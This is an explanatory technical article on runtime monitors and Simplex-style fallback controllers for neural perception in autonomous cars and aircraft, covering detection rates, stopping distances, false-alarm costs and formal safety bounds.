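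The image monitor was better at recognising damaged images. With moderate defocus blur, it rejected every image, which is sensible because the network failed on 42 per cent of them. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, the network failed on 39 per cent of images, but the monitor caught only about one in six of these errors, probably because this effect changes the four measured properties less. Checks for unfamiliar images also miss errors on images that look ordinary.

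### Patterns inside the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues gave the taxiing aircraft a guard that checks for patterns of neuron values associated with errors. They ran TaxiNet on 5,554 separate images and trained decision trees to recognise when its estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One resulting rule, which combines eight conditions on neuron values, matched 755 of these images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them. The guard rejects any image that matches a rule supported by enough examples.

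The guard accepted 82.1 per cent of the 11,108 test images. Accuracy rose from 62.4 per cent on the full set to 65.8 per cent on the accepted images for position, and from 70.0 to 76.0 per cent for heading. The guard rejected 34 per cent of the images with a wrong heading class and 11 per cent of those with a correct one. Some rejections in the second group may be justified, since an estimate can be in the correct class and still be off by more than 5 degrees.

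The guard was most effective against the most dangerous error, a right heading reported as left, and removed 135 of 211 cases. It removed only two of the 91 cases in which a left heading was reported as straight. Its rules cover only error patterns that were common in the images used to find the rules, so a new kind of error may match none of them. In the runway study, such a monitor did badly on unfamiliar images. With the strongest image noise, the network failed on 82 per cent of images, and the monitor of the network's internal values caught 6 per cent of those failures.

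When an image fails the taxiing guard, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. If failures were independent, it would abort about three times in 100 million attempts, but darkness or a dirty lens could make all ten images fail. In the published model, the plane stays where it is while the system takes new images, but a real plane keeps rolling.

### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

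An alarm is useful only if the machine can still do something safe. The Simplex architecture, which Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, has a capable but unproven main controller, a simpler fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. The decision module relies on a recoverable set $\mathcal{R}$ of safe states, from which the fallback controller $g_F$ keeps the system safe:

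$$f(x, g_F(x)) \in \mathcal{R} \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{R}.$$

The module blocks any command that would take the system out of $\mathcal{R}$ and switches to the fallback. Every state in which a switch can occur must therefore lie in the recoverable set. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) explicitly requires a proof of this before operation, though it assumes that the switch takes no time.

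For a car whose fallback is to brake in its lane, the recoverable set contains the states with enough clear road ahead. At speed $v$, with braking deceleration $a$ and a delay $\tau$ between the violation and the start of braking, the car needs

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. A detection delay of half a second adds 10 metres, so the proof must require the obstacle to be at least 35 metres away when perception fails. If the proof accounts only for the braking distance and perception fails at 30 metres, the alarm comes when the obstacle is 20 metres away, 5 metres short of the distance needed to stop.

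The delay includes taking the image, running the monitor and applying the brakes. *RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 15 of 18 failures of a real robot packing reels, without false triggers, but each check took about 0.2 seconds. The car would travel 4 metres during that check alone. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives a rate of about one check per second for monitors based on large vision-language models, and the car would travel 20 metres in that second.

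The recoverable set also depends on the available fallback. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted simulated robot arms from many points in their failed runs. In one test condition, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which carrying on would probably have succeeded. Adding a scripted recovery as a second option raised the number to 34. In other conditions, the same script made success less likely.

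If engineers can't prove a good fallback controller safe in advance, they can check its behaviour during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that these run-time checks can replace the advance proof. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft avoided collisions even though their neural controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

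### What the fallback can rely on

Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state, but this assumption does not hold when perception has failed. If the perception module reports 50 metres of clear road when there are only 30, the decision module will wrongly calculate that the car can still stop. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared sensing or timing failure can invalidate both the permission to continue and the fallback.

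One solution is a fallback that doesn't need the failed sensor. The automatic system that keeps military aircraft from hitting the ground uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). A car can measure its speed from its wheels and its rotation with a gyroscope, or use an independent radar if the radar doesn't share the fault.

The car can also predict from the last trustworthy estimate. If the monitor may take half a second to detect a violation, every estimate from the last half-second is suspect, so the prediction must start from an older one. When the car made that older estimate, it must have confirmed that the next 35 metres were clear. Braking from 20 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds, so 3 seconds pass between the start of the violation and the stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 4.5 metres in that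 time, so the clear area must extend beyond the lane.

The car must also stay in its lane while it brakes. If its heading is off by 1.5 degrees, it drifts 65 centimetres over the 25 metres, which is about the margin that Ghalan and colleagues' simulated highway car had. A curve makes this harder. The proof therefore needs an upper limit on the monitor's reaction time, which none of the detection rates above provides.

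### The cost of needless stops

A monitor should not trigger a stop at the slightest sign of a contract violation, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and passengers won't use a vehicle that stops every few minutes.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when acting on alarms pays for the robot arms. In simplified form, let $p$ be the share of runs that would fail, $q$ the share of those failures that the monitor catches, $S$ the saving from each catch and $K$ the cost of a needless stop. Alarms pay if the share $r$ of good runs that they interrupt satisfies

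$$r < \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{qS}{K}.$$

Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it interrupted no more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of good runs. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of detection and timing, but acting on their alarms was no better than ignoring them in all 15 comparisons of the two.

This limit doesn't carry over to cars, because a failed run of the robot arm only wasted time. Suppose one drive in 10,000 would end in an accident without the monitor, the monitor catches 80 per cent of these cases, and preventing one accident is worth 1,000 needless stops. Needless stops would then be acceptable on up to 8 per cent of drives. An hour's drive at ten frames per second contains 36,000 frames, so the monitor could stop the car needlessly in only about one frame in 430,000.

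Engineers can reduce unnecessary switches to fallback control by waiting for several alarms in a row. If false alarms occurred independently in 1 per cent of frames, three in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. Waiting for the two extra frames delays the switch by 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels 4 metres. But if each false alarm repeats in the next frame with probability 0.9, the car would stop about every two minutes.

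### When to switch back

In the original Simplex architecture, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. Phan and colleagues return control to the main controller if a simulation shows that doing so would not trigger another switch in the near future, or if the current state is far enough from the switching boundary. (Their formula for the second rule uses the largest distance to a state that triggers a switch, but they apparently meant the smallest.) Making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for staying in control keeps the system from switching back and forth.

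The driving system *AutoAgent0* (2026) resumes normal control once a proposed path passes its safety check. If no path passes, it brakes, and the braking lacks the assurance that a checked path would have. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) keeps the fallback in control for a minimum time, but its switching conditions were never met in the tests, so the tests do not show how well this works.

After a perception failure, the fallback should keep control until there is positive evidence of recovery, even if the alarm has ended. In the deer scenario, a car that resumed driving when the alarm ended would have accelerated towards an animal that neither camera nor lidar had detected. Evidence of recovery could include another sensor confirming that the road is clear, or the car leaving the area where the radar last reported an obstacle.

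### Learning from recorded violations

The true state often becomes known later. Once a car has passed an obstacle, its recordings show where the obstacle was when the camera missed it. Engineers can then check the old estimates against the contract and decide what to change.

Suppose the toy car's contract allows errors of up to 0.3 metres, and the car is 0.5 metres from the lane centre. An estimate of 1.0 metre violates the contract but does no harm, so engineers can enlarge the allowed set to include it and repeat the proof of correctness. An estimate of −0.3 metres would take the car out of the safe set, so no correct contract for this controller can allow it. Engineers then have to improve the perception module, change the controller or exclude the conditions in which the error occurred. After each change, they need to run new conformance tests on fresh data.

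A monitor that catches 34 per cent of errors, as the taxiing guard did for headings, probably misses nearly 200 errors for every 100 it records. Engineers therefore also need to label a random sample of frames without alarms. Recordings can reveal gradual deterioration too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests watching for signs such as increasingly frequent interventions, even when no single event counts as a failure.

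Including the errors themselves in the record matters. In a pendulum test by Phan and colleagues, controllers trained on the safe replacements for their bad commands still produced unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while controllers trained on the bad commands, with a penalty, produced none. The test concerned controllers, but a perception network that never trains on the images it got wrong may well repeat its mistakes.

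### What remains when the monitor errs

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the decision module and the fallback controller run correctly in every control cycle. An operating system crash can disable both. Even when the software runs, the monitor may permit an unsafe action.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, derive what is left of the guarantee in that case. Let $\alpha_t$ bound the chance that the commands permitted at step $t$ include an unsafe one, whatever happened before, and let $\eta$ bound the chance that the advance proof fails, including its claims about the fallback. Then

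$$P(\text{unsafe run}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta.$$

The bound holds for any main controller, even one chosen to exploit the monitor's mistakes. It requires a limit on the chance that at least one permitted command is unsafe. If a monitor instead tests each proposal separately and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe ones, a planner that tries ten unsafe proposals has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming the tests are independent.

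At ten decisions per second, keeping the sum below $10^{-7}$ per hour requires an $\alpha_t$ of about $3\cdot10^{-12}$. The actual risk may be much lower, because many wrongly permitted commands would do no harm, but the theorem doesn't account for this.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no better algorithm can overcome. Suppose two states require different safe commands, and the distributions of everything the monitor can observe in them differ by at most $\delta$, where 0 means identical and 1 means perfectly distinguishable. If the monitor permits an unsafe command with probability at most $\alpha$ and fails to permit a useful one with probability at most $\beta$, then

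$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

For example, the toy car in a crosswind may be 0.6 metres left or right of the centre, with a constant bias in each case that makes the module report zero. The car must move at least 10 centimetres right in the first case and at least 10 centimetres left in the second, but the estimates are identical, so $\delta = 0$. A monitor that permits unsafe corrections at most 1 per cent of the time therefore cannot guarantee permitting useful ones more than 1 per cent of the time. To do better, the car needs a measurement that distinguishes the two positions, such as one from a second sensor without the same bias.
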